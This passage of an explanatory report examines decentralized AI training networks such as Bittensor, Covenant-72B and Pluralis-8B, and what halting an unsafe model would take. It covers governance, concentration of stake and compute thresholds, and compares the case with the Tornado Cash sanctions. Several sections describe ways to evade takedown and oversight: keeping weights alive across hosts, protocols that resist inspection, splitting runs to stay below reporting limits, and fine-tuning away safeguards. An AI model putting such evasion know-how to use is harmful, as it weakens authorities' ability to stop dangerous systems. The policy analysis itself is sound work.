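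Dare also drew criticism. The TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* traces transfers of 34,700 and 2,506 TAO, worth roughly $10 million in total, from the sale of his subnet tokens within hours of the announcement. TAO fell from about $337 to $262, and many holders accused Dare of cashing out at their expense. Fish, the pseudonymous owner of another subnet, said that Steeves had built the first versions of Templar and Grail, given them to Dare and helped pay for the work. If so, Dare had reason to be grateful to Steeves, but had also depended on him from the start.

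Covenant shut down its three subnets when it left, according to BlockEden.xyz. But it could not remove the subnets' places on the chain or their tokens. Subnet 3, formerly Templar, has since resumed under the name Teutonic, and The TAO Daily reports that it is working on a 24-billion-parameter model. Covenant-72B also survived the split because its developers had already released the weights.

### Buying a subnet

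TAO Times' *From crisis to conviction* reports that Steeves presented new rules for owning subnets six days after Covenant left. Under these rules, people lock up a subnet's alpha to earn a score called conviction, and whoever has the highest score can take the subnet from its owner. BlockEden.xyz reports that Steeves planned to apply the rules first to Covenant's three former subnets.

Bittensor started recording conviction before making it count toward ownership in July. Only subnets more than a year old can be taken over. At first, a takeover required everyone's combined conviction to exceed 10 percent of the subnet's alpha. Since August, a single challenger has needed 18 percent.

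Conviction builds up slowly. If a challenger permanently locks a share $m$ of the alpha, the score after $t$ days is roughly

$$c(t) = m\,(1 - e^{-t/43})$$

Someone who locks 20 percent needs about 99 days to reach 18 percent. Locking 25 percent shortens this to 55 days, and locking 36 percent shortens it to about 30. The subnet's owner has an advantage because alpha locked for the owner's account counts in full immediately. An owner with enough alpha could therefore wait until a challenger came close and then lock more.

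The new rules make it harder for an owner to abandon a subnet and keep collecting income from it. They also let a rich investor take over a subnet even if its owner runs it well. The triumvirate can still change how fast conviction builds up, so it has some influence over how quickly a takeover can happen.

### How concentrated the stake is

Under Yuma Consensus, the holders of a majority of a subnet's stake can control its miners' pay, though stake gives them no control over Bittensor's blocks. Lui and Sun measured how many wallets would be needed for such a majority. They work at FLock.io, which has its own decentralized AI platform, so they may have a commercial interest in finding weaknesses in Bittensor.

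Lui and Sun collected about 6.7 million daily records from all 64 subnets that existed at the time, covering 121,567 wallets from March 2023 to February 12, 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1 percent of wallets held 90 percent of the stake, and they held less than half in only three subnets. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 percent of wallets would have been enough for a majority.

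Most of these wallets belonged to miners, who often need little stake to do their work. Including them makes the distribution look more unequal than it would among validators, who vote on pay. But even among validators alone, Lui and Sun found that the richest 1 percent held 66 percent of the stake in the median subnet.

Another measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of everyone's shares. Ten equal holders would have an index of 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. The median for validators was 0.06, about what 17 equal holders would have. Older subnets and those with more wallets tended to be less concentrated.

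One person may own several wallets, which would make control more concentrated than the number of wallets indicates. But much of a validator's stake may come from people who can move it to another validator if they dislike the first one's decisions.

Lui and Sun compare holding a majority of stake on Bittensor to a 51 percent attack on Bitcoin, in which the attacker can reverse or block transactions. Stakeholders with a majority couldn't do that, but they could drive out miners by refusing to pay them. Lui and Sun suggest ignoring any stake above the 88th percentile, so that it would take more wallets to form a majority. A rich validator might get around this limit by splitting their stake among several wallets.

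Their data stop the day before Bittensor introduced a separate token for each subnet, so today's figures may be quite different. Yellow's more recent *Bittensor’s Decentralized AI Network Is Growing, But Who Actually Controls It?* states that the top 64 validators controlled all payments to subnets in April 2026, but Bittensor had replaced that system more than a year earlier.

Large holders of TAO still have influence across the network. By Bittensor's count in July 2026, nearly half of all TAO was in root, where it counts toward a validator's stake in every subnet, though at a reduced value. In a subnet with little alpha, validators with enough root stake may be able to outvote the people who know its work best.

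### The central parts of training runs

A training run can depend on companies that have no role in the blockchain. Lidin and colleagues describe how each participant in Covenant-72B's training uploaded updates to an account with the internet company Cloudflare, and the others downloaded them from there. This was fast and worked even if participants couldn't connect to each other directly. If Cloudflare had closed the accounts, though, the run would have had to stop until everyone moved to another storage service.

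The run also depended on the validator that chose each round's contributors. Without it, participants could have continued training separately, but they would have had no agreed way to combine their work. The validator could also have excluded an honest participant by giving them a low score.

Covenant's developers made other decisions for the whole group. When the model's progress slowed near the end of training, they reduced the strength of each round's combined update to 65 percent of its previous level. Every participant had to use the same setting, or their copies of the model would have diverged. Participants who disagreed could leave, but they could not vote through the blockchain on how to train the model.

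Pluralis had more control over its 2026 run. Agora had a single gatekeeper program, which Avraham and colleagues call the Authorizer. Computers left the run about 15 times a day on average. If the Authorizer had stopped admitting computers and departures had continued at that rate, half of the roughly 60 outside computers would have been gone in less than three days. Pluralis's own computers could have continued, though more slowly.

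The outsiders could not have continued training without Pluralis, because they had no copy of the first and last stages. But in Covenant-72B's run, any group with enough hardware could have continued from its latest full copy of the model if it also had the training text and a new place to exchange updates.

### Restarting from a copy

Bittensor's code is public, and anyone who keeps a full copy of the chain has a record of every balance, stake and subnet. If the Foundation stopped producing blocks, others could start a new chain from that record. They would have to replace the list of approved producers and the three administrator keys, then run it on their own computers. Users could keep their old keys and balances.

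Bittensor's developers already do much of this when they test each upgrade on a copy of the live chain. The table shows who could stop each part of these systems and what others would need to restart it.

| Part of the system | Who could stop it | Could others restart it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bittensor's blocks | The Foundation | Yes, on a copied chain with new producers |
| Software upgrades | The triumvirate | Yes, if the copied chain has new administrator keys |
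| Miners' pay in a subnet | Holders of most of its stake | Yes, by buying a majority or moving to another subnet |
| A subnet's work | Its owner could withdraw the software and staff | Yes, as happened with Subnet 3 |
| Storage for Covenant-72B's training | Cloudflare | Yes, with another storage service |
| Choice of Covenant-72B's contributors | The validator that selected them | Yes, if participants agreed on another validator |
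| Admission to Pluralis's run | Pluralis | Not without the stages Pluralis held |

Persuading people to use the copy would be harder. Exchanges would have to decide whether to trade its tokens, and miners would have to believe the tokens were worth earning. If the new chain's token were worth a tenth as much as TAO was in July, a year's new tokens would be worth only about $25 million, and many miners might leave. Several groups could also start rival copies with the same balances, and none would have a clear claim to be the real Bittensor.

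People would have the strongest reason to move to a copy of the chain if the original stopped completely. If the Foundation only ignored one miner's transactions, or the triumvirate changed a rule that hurt one subnet, most users would lose nothing by staying. The people affected could still copy the chain, but they might be the only ones who use the copy.

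## What stopping an unsafe model would require

When the Opentensor Foundation halted Bittensor's chain in 2024, everyone's tokens froze, but the miners' machines kept running. To stop an unsafe model, an authority would have to end its training, cut off the service that runs it, or delete its weights. The authority's chances of success depend mostly on who has a copy of the model.

### A training run

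Large training runs take weeks, so an authority has some time. Covenant-72B took about 80 days and Pluralis-8B took 40.

The participants in such a network may be easier to find than to stop. In Pluralis's run, as Avraham and colleagues describe it, every computer needed a public internet address that the others could reach, and workers renewed their entries in a shared directory every 30 seconds. Pluralis tracked which computers were present with a program that joined the network like any other participant and read this directory. An authority that got a computer admitted could probably read it too. It would still have to connect each address to a person, and some of those people might live in countries that refuse to help.

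Going to the organizer would be quicker when a run has one. Pluralis gave each admitted computer a credential that soon expired, so it could have shut out all the outsiders by refusing to renew their credentials. For runs without an organizer, Long suggests that outsiders might be able to disrupt a dangerous run as a last resort if the network checks submitted work imperfectly. Better checking would remove that option.

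Saved copies of a model survive when the computers training it are stopped. Pluralis saved its model to cloud storage every 500 steps, or about every seven hours, so it could have resumed elsewhere after a sudden halt with little lost. In Covenant-72B's run, every participant had a full copy to continue from. An unfinished model may also be good enough to use. Pluralis ended its run after less than 40 percent of the planned steps. Halting a run limits how capable the model becomes, but if the model is already dangerous, the authority also has to find the saved copies.

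### A running service

A service that helps people commit fraud does more damage every hour it runs, so a shutdown that took weeks would be too slow. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline in less than five hours because it ran the model itself. If many independent hosts each have the whole model, an authority has to reach all of them, since any one can keep answering queries alone.

A model split into stages stops when any one stage has no hosts left, but the authority has to remove that stage's hosts faster than new ones join. A middle stage of Pluralis-8B has about 0.9 billion weights, or 3.6 gigabytes at 32 bits each. Over a connection of 200 megabits per second, the last surviving host could send these weights to a new host in about two and a half minutes. Sending a stage with 10 billion weights at 16 bits each would take about 13 minutes.

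These times apply only if replacements are waiting, which is plausible for a service that pays well. Computers joined Pluralis's run 107 times in one day in May 2026, while it still had free places. New hosts can also start serving a finished model sooner than they can start training one, because the finished model's weights no longer change. In Pluralis's run, a newcomer needed about seven hours to catch up with the changing weights.

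After a successful shutdown, the weights are still on the hosts' disks. The service can return when the hosts reconnect, unless the authority has seized the machines or the hosts have deleted their files.

### Copies of the weights

A model with public weights has to be stopped before anyone finishes downloading it. Covenant-72B takes up about 145 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which someone with a 500-megabit connection could download in less than 40 minutes. Nobody has a complete list of the people who downloaded it, and Covenant AI's departure from Bittensor did not remove any of their copies.

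Kryś and colleagues argue that an authority can still make such a model harder to use on a large scale by acting against data centers. This does little to stop someone who needs only one private copy.

| | Who has all the weights | What halting the network ends | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | Anyone who downloaded them | Any further training or service by the network | The finished model |
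| Pluralis-8B, during training | Pluralis | The training run | Pluralis's saved copies |
| Unextractable model | Nobody, if the protection works | Use of the model | Separate pieces on the hosts' disks |

Of the three kinds of model, an authority could stop only the unextractable one by halting its hosts, and whether that would work depends on how well the protection against extraction works.

### Pieces that stop fitting together

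Splitting a model into stages held by different participants doesn't by itself prevent someone from collecting the whole model. A participant could copy one stage, leave, rejoin under another name and copy the next, until they had them all. Long and colleagues designed Unextractable Protocol Models to prevent this by changing the stages every so often, so that stages copied at different times don't fit together.

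Suppose the first stage of a tiny model multiplies its input by 6 and the second multiplies the result by 5, so the whole model multiplies by 30. The hosts pick a random number, 2. The first stage multiplies its weight by 2 and gets 12, and the second divides its weight by 2 and gets 2.5, so the model still multiplies by 30. Next they pick 3, and the weights become 36 and about 0.83. Someone who copied the first stage before the second change and the second stage after it has 12 and 0.83, which together multiply by about 10 instead of 30.

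Real models use matrices, which are tables of numbers. If $V_i$ is the last matrix in one stage and $U_{i+1}$ is the first in the next, the hosts choose a random matrix $T$ that has an inverse and make the replacements

$$V_i \leftarrow V_i\,T \qquad\qquad U_{i+1} \leftarrow T^{-1}\,U_{i+1}$$

The model's output stays the same because $T\,T^{-1}$ cancels out. The hosts then delete $T$. To combine pieces of the model taken at different times, a thief would need the product of all the changes in between, which for a model with a billion weights is a matrix of more than four million numbers.

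A host knows the most recent change, so it can convert its piece by one step. The network therefore makes newcomers wait for two changes before they join, which takes a minute if the stages change every 30 seconds. Language models also have shortcuts that carry information past each layer. These shortcuts tie every stage to the changes at both its ends, so a thief can't assemble the model one pair of stages at a time and has to collect all the stages within three consecutive changes.

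### What Pluralis tested

Long and colleagues applied 10,000 changes to two finished models with 0.5 billion and 1 billion weights. At 32 bits per number, the models predicted text as well as before. At 16 bits, rounding errors built up until the models were useless, so each host has to keep a more precise copy on disk and make the changes there. Changing the billion-weight model every 30 seconds slowed it by about 3 percent and used 0.1 percent more bandwidth and 10 percent more graphics card memory.

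They also trained three sizes of GPT-2 with and without the changes. The final losses differed by at most 0.01, and the changes made the smallest model take 1.6 percent longer to train. The method worked with a training rule called Muon, but it doesn't work with AdamW, which is more common and which Pluralis used for Pluralis-8B. AdamW keeps a running average of squared gradients, and squaring removes the plus and minus signs that a host would need to convert that record after a change.

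Each of these tests ran on a single machine. Nobody has shown that the method works among strangers on slow connections, or that it resists attackers who learn something from a host's timing or memory use.

### How someone might still get a full copy

A thief could take pieces that don't fit together and retrain them. Long and colleagues tried this with the billion-weight model. The mismatched pieces were no better at first than an untrained model. Retraining them to a reasonable level took at least 60 percent as much computing as training from scratch, and reaching a higher level took about 80 percent.

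In 2024, Long wanted stealing a model to cost more than training it, but these results fall short of that. The 2026 paper argues that even a tenth of the training cost would be too much for most attackers. That may be true of hobbyists, but a company that could afford a $20 million training run might save $8 million by collecting the pieces first.

Another attack would need hardly any computing. If the same text passes through the model twice, a thief who sees both signals can compare them and work out the missing change. Long and colleagues consider this impractical because hosts can't choose which text they receive. A host could send false signals to create a match, but these should look odd next to the signals from other hosts of the same stage. They don't report testing this defense.

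A thief might also collect every stage quickly enough by luck. Suppose the thief controls a share $p$ of all the machines, the model has $S$ stages with $R$ hosts each, and the network reassigns machines at random after each change. Over $T$ changes, the chance of success is

$$1-\bigl(1-a^{S}\bigr)^{T-2} \qquad\text{where}\qquad a = 1-(1-p)^{3R}$$

A model split into fewer stages is much easier to steal. If each stage has ten hosts and the network reassigns machines every 30 seconds for 40 days, a thief who controls half a percent of the machines has an 11 percent chance of getting a seven-stage model, but only a 0.03 percent chance of getting a ten-stage one. The real risk should be lower, because the network would keep machines in the same stage and make newcomers wait.

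The protection assumes that most participants are honest and that no attacker has a machine in every stage. Seven hosts who trusted one another and each held a different stage of a seven-stage model could combine their current pieces into a complete model. An authority that seized one host from each stage at the same moment could do the same and examine the result. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method otherwise prevents anyone from inspecting or disabling the weights, and that it could help people host harmful AI without fear of a takedown. They suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model's behavior and enforce rules for its use.

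### How many hosts would have to go offline

Pluralis-8B's run had 8 hosts in the first stage, about 16 in each of the five middle stages, and 16 in the last, for a total of 104. If an unextractable model had the same arrangement, taking the 8 first-stage hosts offline would stop it, even with the other 96 still running. But the model would survive the loss of 97 hosts if the remaining seven each held a different stage.

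If every host leaves with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance that every stage keeps at least one host is

$$(1-q^{8})\,(1-q^{16})^{6}$$

| Chance that each host leaves | Chance that the model survives |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% |
| 70% | 92% |
| 80% | 70% |
| 90% | 17% |

An authority would therefore do much better to identify and pressure the hosts of the smallest stage than to pressure hosts at random. It could also slow the service well before stopping it. Every query passes through every stage, so if all the stages were equally fast and one lost 12 of its 16 hosts, the whole model could handle only a quarter as many queries.

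The network could protect itself by having more hosts in each stage, but this would also make the model easier to steal. By the same formula, the thief with half a percent of the machines would almost certainly get the seven-stage model if each stage had 50 hosts instead of ten. Adding more stages would make theft harder again, but it would also give the model more places to fail.

If a stage were lost, the surviving hosts might be able to train a replacement while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Nobody has measured how much computing that would take, but it might take far less than training the whole model again. Ordinary backups wouldn't help much, because a copy of one stage from an hour earlier would no longer match the others. If all the hosts went offline at once, though, the stages on their disks would still match, and the hosts could restart the model by reconnecting. To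 shut the model down permanently, an authority would have to make sure that hosts completely deleted at least one stage.

### Reporting thresholds

An authority can't stop a model it doesn't know about. Compute governance is meant to solve this by monitoring the hardware. Ansari gives three reasons computing is easier to regulate than data or algorithms: large training runs draw a lot of power, governments can restrict who buys advanced chips, and anyone can count the operations a run uses.

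Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The EU AI Act sets extra duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 covers developers whose models used more than 10²⁶. A treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025 would ban pretraining above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the EU amount, which puts it below both laws' thresholds. The treaty would have allowed both Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B, but with monitoring.

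Ansari notes that the existing rules rely on developers to report their own figures, which no government can independently check. A company that reports falsely risks a penalty. If a network had no organizer, it is unclear who would file the report.

Other rules apply to hardware. Scher and colleagues' treaty would require owners to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. These rules assume that important models need large clusters, but *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) extrapolates from smaller experiments that distributed training on hardware below the reporting limits could exceed every existing or proposed training threshold. Kryś and colleagues warn that a developer could also avoid oversight by splitting a run into smaller jobs at different cloud companies, which they think would be hard to detect unless the companies shared information.

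These hardware rules could still cover some open networks. Each Covenant-72B participant needed at least eight B200 chips. By Rahman's figures for that generation of chip, eight have about 18 times the computing speed of one H100, so the treaty would have required every participant to register.

### Finding the hardware

A chip registry would record who owns each advanced chip, and when it changes hands or goes out of use. Rahman considers this especially useful against distributed training, which is less efficient than training in one place and so needs more chips in total. A registry would be less reliable while many older, unregistered chips were still in use.

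Registration could also help the authority confirm where chips are. A server at a known location sends a chip a puzzle that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. The signal can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 3,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometers away. A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. If many chips stopped answering at once, the authority would know that something was wrong.

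Most chips in use today can't do this, and many can't be upgraded. Another proposal would make chips stop working unless they regularly renewed a license. Chips that count their own operations are further off. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. If work started now, they would become common between 2032 and the end of 2034.

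Memory-based thresholds could come sooner. Existing and proposed rules measure a cluster by its speed, but memory limits how large a model it can hold. Rahman wants owners to register any cluster with more speed or more memory than 16 H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes in total. Someone avoiding registration would then need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about 50 percent more. Ordinary research workstations and servers with eight H100s would stay below the limit. Rahman expects the rule to make evasion expensive and easier to notice, but not to prevent it.

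More sites also mean more people who know about the project. Rahman suggests paying whistleblowers who report illegal training, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties to people who report financial crimes. The US Senate has passed a bill with similar rewards for reporting violations of chip export rules. Such a program needs no new hardware and could start right away, but it would have trouble reaching people working on a foreign government's secret project.

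Inspectors could then visit suspicious sites at short notice. The United States and Russia did this at each other's nuclear facilities, up to 18 times a year. A single site may contain evidence that leads to the others. But with newer methods, training can continue after a network loses several sites, so Rahman recommends inspecting a suspected network's sites at the same time.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against governments |
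|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower rewards | High | Low |
| Memory-based threshold | Medium | Medium |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium |

These effectiveness ratings are Rahman's own judgments. Rahman also rejects slowing down internet connections, which would harm ordinary users, and monitoring internet traffic, which would probably reveal too little because most traffic is encrypted.

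Monitoring inside data centers is more promising, at least when their owners cooperate. Ansari reports that software has recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network activity. But the software is less accurate when training is spread over several providers, and nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work.

Rahman has in mind one wealthy developer that buys all the hardware and keeps it secret, whereas token networks recruit strangers in public. Pluralis had a website that showed its run's progress and where the participating computers were. An authority wouldn't need a whistleblower to learn that such a run existed.

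Tracking down the hardware could be harder, though. No single buyer appears in the sales records, because participants already own their machines or buy them separately. More than half of the outside computers in Pluralis-8B's run had gaming cards, which a registry of data-center chips wouldn't include. A participant with one card would also be far below any cluster threshold, and might see nothing suspicious in renting the card out for training. Registries and inspections therefore suit runs like Covenant-72B's better than runs like Pluralis-8B's.

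### Mueller's objection

Pluralis-8B's run used gaming cards, which somewhat supports Mueller's view that governing AI computing is unrealistic because it would require control over practically all networked computers. To prevent every such run, a government would have to regulate equipment in millions of homes, which most people would probably find unacceptable.

Supporters of compute governance can reply that they don't need to control every computer. Training Pluralis-8B took less than a ten-thousandth as much computing as the largest known company training run. Frontier models still depend on specialized chips, and a rule that starts at 16 H100s exempts almost everyone's computer. Kryś and colleagues add that the new training methods change where the computing happens but not how much a strong model needs. Fast memory can account for nearly half the cost of advanced chips, making the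 chips too expensive for most people. For these reasons, they expect export controls on chips to remain useful.

Mueller's objection will probably get stronger over time for any given level of capability. Rahman cites an estimate that better training methods cut the computing needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10²³ in three years, less than Covenant-72B used. To keep covering such models, a government would have to lower its thresholds repeatedly, until they applied to small companies, universities and eventually hobbyists.

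The same improvements would help large companies build still stronger models, so monitoring big clusters could remain a good way to find the most capable ones. But it would become less and less effective against older models that are already dangerous enough. Kryś and colleagues want researchers to prioritize making society more resilient to capabilities that spread this way.

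## What law and money can reach

A government that can't find a network's hardware can still scare away its users or make it unprofitable to run. The best-documented attempt involved Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from and runs on code that not even its developers can change. US sanctions left the code untouched, but most of the service's activity disappeared within a month.

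### The sanctions on Tornado Cash

Payments on the Ethereum blockchain are public, so anyone can follow money from one account to the next. Tornado Cash hides the link between accounts by mixing deposits of equal size. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) explains that, for example, a user can deposit exactly 1 ETH, Ethereum's currency, along with a code made from a secret number. Later the user proves that they know the secret for one of the deposits, without revealing which one, and withdraws 1 ETH to a new account. The more people use the pool, the harder it is to match deposits with withdrawals.

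The rules are written in smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain. Orrick's *5 Things to Know About OFAC Sanctioning Crypto Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022) points out that this code can run without maintenance from its developers.

On August 8, 2022, the U.S. Department of the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, making it illegal for Americans to deal with the service. In its announcement, *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash*, the department said that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the service since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a team of North Korean government hackers.

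Cristodaro and colleagues counted deposits and withdrawals on three blockchains. Before the sanctions, Ethereum averaged about 6,000 a week. Within a month of the sanctions, activity on all three had fallen by more than 90 percent, and on Ethereum it settled in the low hundreds a week. Deposits and withdrawals in the 100 ETH pool almost stopped, while use of the pools for smaller amounts declined more gradually. Each user who left also reduced the privacy of those who remained, which gave them another reason to leave.

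Much of the pressure came from private companies. Popular wallet programs blocked the service or displayed warnings, and some companies that pass transactions to the blockchain refused to handle the service's traffic. The two blockchains with weaker American ties lost nearly as much activity as Ethereum, perhaps because people used the same wallets on all three. The study lacked a similar, unsanctioned service for comparison and a way to track users who moved elsewhere. Fortune (2022) noted that anyone could copy the open-source code and relaunch it under a new name.

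Some of Ethereum's block producers also excluded Tornado Cash transactions. Many producers get ready-made blocks through go-betweens called relays. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) found that, at first, more than 80 percent of these blocks went through relays that promised to obey the sanctions, though all of those relays let some forbidden transactions through.

Even if 80 percent of all Ethereum blocks had excluded these transactions, a user would have waited only about five blocks on average, or one minute. The chance of still waiting after 20 blocks would have been $0.8^{20}$, or about 1 percent. Exclusion from blocks therefore can't explain much of the 90 percent fall. On Bittensor, the Opentensor Foundation produces the blocks, so it could keep a transaction out for as long as it wanted.

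### Code that nobody owns

Six users of Tornado Cash challenged the sanctions in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* and won in a federal appeals court on November 26, 2024 (Levin, McDonald and colleagues, *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*). The law that Treasury had used lets it block property, and the court held that the unchangeable contracts weren't property because no one could own them or stop others from using them (Greenberg Traurig, 2024).

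A lower court had compared the contracts to vending machines, which also work without a person present. According to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025), the appeals court rejected the comparison because a vending machine, unlike the contracts, has an owner.

Treasury didn't appeal. It lifted the sanctions on March 21, 2025, and described this as its own choice. Cristodaro and colleagues mention a limited recovery afterward in their summary, but their weekly counts show no clear rebound by June 2025. Three months may have been too short for users to return, especially while one founder was facing trial.

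In August 2025, a federal jury in New York convicted that founder, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jurors couldn't agree on two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions. Storm then asked the judge to overturn the conviction. Prosecutors had focused on what the founders still controlled, including the website most people used to reach the contracts.

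Bittensor would have trouble using the argument that worked in *Van Loon*. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) stresses that the court distinguished unchangeable contracts from those that an operator can update or disconnect. Three keyholders can replace Bittensor's software, and the Foundation has shown that it can halt transactions. Giving up these powers would strengthen the network's legal defense and its resistance to shutdown. Even then, the participants' tokens, servers and bank accounts would be property.

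### What carries over to AI networks

Tornado Cash needs almost nothing to stay available because its contracts take up very little space on computers that people run for Ethereum anyway. An AI model needs someone to keep paying for chips and electricity, so a legal threat that scares off enough hosts would shut down the service, even if users still wanted it.

AI networks also need continual work from developers. Bittensor changed its rule for distributing new TAO four times between February 2025 and July 2026, and a model that nobody updates falls behind its competitors. Training runs need storage too, which Covenant-72B's participants rented from Cloudflare. An authority could pressure the developers and the storage providers.

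In other ways, AI would be harder to suppress. A language model answers just as well with few users, unlike a mixer, which needs many users to offer much privacy. Sanctions might therefore not set off the same rush to leave. They also wouldn't affect someone who runs downloaded weights at home.

The users who obeyed sanctions would probably be those with the most to lose from breaking the law. A British hospital would probably drop a sanctioned model immediately, while a criminal already using it for fraud might continue. Sanctions could therefore remove the useful services that the networks' supporters want to protect without stopping the misuse that worries critics.

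### Companies with names and addresses

Many of the organizations behind these networks are ordinary companies. In 2025, Kryś and colleagues estimated that six startups in the field had raised about $145 million from investors, including $50 million for Nous Research, $43 million for Gensyn and $20 million for Prime Intellect. A startup can move abroad, but it still has staff, bank accounts, and investors who want to avoid prosecution.

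Some subnet owners are even easier to find. Astrid Intelligence, a London-listed company, holds the owner key to Bittensor's Subnet 127. According to its *Subnet 127 update*, another group, Zils, runs the subnet as an Astrid project, and Astrid reports the subnet's revenue and costs as its own. Astrid sold 200,000 of the subnet's tokens for 400 TAO, worth about $75,000 at July's price, and kept a holding worth roughly 3,000 TAO.

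A British court could order Astrid to stop funding the subnet, withdraw its software or hand over the key. The miners might continue with a copy of the software, but without the company that had been organizing the work. Someone else could eventually take over the subnet by locking up enough of its tokens.

Law and money can also reach large validators. One of them, Yuma, belongs to Digital Currency Group, the American company that Barry Silbert runs. Disrupts' *Yuma hits $200m staked on Bittensor as AI-crypto rails draw enterprise*, based on Yuma's own announcement, puts Yuma's stake at more than $200 million. At July's TAO price, that would be about 1.1 million TAO, or nearly a tenth of all TAO in existence.

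An American court could order Yuma to give a dangerous model's miners a score of zero. Under Yuma Consensus, this would end their pay only if the validators refusing to support them held more than half of that subnet's stake. The court might achieve this by ordering several large validators to do the same. The miners could still serve the model without pay, or move to a subnet where other validators held most of the stake.

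Exchanges may matter more than any single validator, because miners need somewhere to sell their tokens. In its 2022 announcement, Treasury told cryptocurrency firms to treat mixers in general as high-risk. A similar warning about an AI network could lead exchanges to drop its token. Cloud companies could close the accounts of miners who rent chips from them. Both measures would work better against participants who depend on large, law-abiding businesses than against those who own their hardware and can sell tokens privately.

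### Who counts as the developer

AI law usually puts duties on whoever develops a model. The EU AI Act defines a model's provider as a person or body that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the European market under its own name, even if the model is free.

Covenant AI is probably the provider of Covenant-72B, because it organized the training, named the model and published the weights. Miners supplied the computing and buyers of subnet tokens paid for much of it, but neither group released the model under its own name. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, when several parties develop a model together, the coordinator is usually the provider.

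The guidelines generally treat a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. Covenant-72B took almost five times that much, so the Act's basic duties should apply to it. Open models are exempt from much of the required documentation, but Covenant AI would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Stricter duties, such as testing for severe risks and reporting serious incidents, normally apply only to much larger training runs. Pluralis-8B falls below even the 10²³ threshold.

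Someone who removes Covenant-72B's safeguards could also fall outside the rules for model providers. Under the guidelines, a person who modifies a model usually becomes its new provider only after using more than a third of the original training compute, and fine-tuning a model to ignore its safeguards takes far less. The Commission can ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but Covenant AI has no way to recall copies others have downloaded.

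California's SB 53 covers anyone who trained a sufficiently large model or initiated its training, so it could cover the organizer of a network's training run even if strangers did all the computing. But Covenant-72B's training was far too small for the law to apply.

These laws would be harder to apply to a network with no organizer, though courts have dealt with groups of token holders before. In 2022, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued Ooki DAO, a trading service whose founders had handed control to its token holders. The regulator delivered the court papers through the service's online help chat and a discussion forum. Nobody defended the case, and in June 2023 a judge imposed a $643,542 penalty and ordered the website shut down.

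A federal judge in California ruled in November 2024 that a lawsuit could go ahead on the theory that large investors in Lido DAO, a cryptocurrency service, were partners in it. Partners can be personally liable for what their business does. If courts applied this idea to AI networks, an investor that helped govern one might be liable for harm its models caused. Most small miners would have a better defense, since they contribute computing power and have little say in how anyone uses the result.

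### When the token loses value

A government may not have to identify the miners if it can make mining unprofitable. Suppose a miner buys a server for $350,000 and expects it to last four years, a cost of about $240 a day. Electricity and other running costs add $80 a day. The miner earns subnet tokens worth 2 TAO a day.

| Price of TAO | Income per day | After running costs | After paying for the server too |
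|---|---|---|---|
| $190 | $380 | $300 | $60 |
| $130 | $260 | $180 | −$60 |
| $95 | $190 | $110 | −$130 |
| $38 | $76 | −$4 | −$244 |

Below $160, which is close to July's price, the miner wouldn't buy another server but would lose more money by leaving the existing one idle than by running it. Switching it off makes sense only below $40.

That assumes the server has no other use. If an AI company would pay $340 a day to rent it, the miner should leave Bittensor as soon as TAO falls below $170. Bitcoin miners don't have that option, because their machines can do little besides mine. An AI network could therefore lose hardware much faster than Bitcoin when its token's price falls.

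Departures help the miners who stay, because they share the same number of tokens among fewer people. If a subnet pays out tokens worth $E$ TAO a day, the price of TAO is $p$, and each server costs $c$ a day in total, the number of servers it can support is about

$$N = \frac{E\,p}{c}$$

At the costs above, 200 new TAO a day can pay for 119 servers when TAO is priced at $190 and 59 when it is priced at $95. Halving the price halves the hardware that new tokens can fund, but the subnet can continue at the smaller size. A small group might be enough to serve a finished model, but a training run would take longer or require a smaller model.

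In late 2026, cryptocurrency prices fell quickly without any government trying to stop a network. Bittensor's token, TAO, lost 10.9 percent in one day in mid-November. *TAO's 10.9% Slide Looks Like a Liquidity Exit* (Brooks, 2026) attributes this to traders pulling out of cryptocurrency in general, not to a problem at Bittensor. On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Bitcoin fell by over 10 percent the next day, to less than $51,000. By the weekend it was below $41,000, half its price a month earlier, according to *Still No Method, and Bitcoin Has Halved* (Ghosts in the Machine, 2026).

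*Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* (Belov, 2026) reports that miners' revenue is under record pressure and that some machines are running at a loss. When enough miners leave, Bitcoin's puzzles become easier, so the remaining machines earn more coins. A large AI model doesn't become easier to run when hosts leave, because it needs the same amount of memory however few remain.

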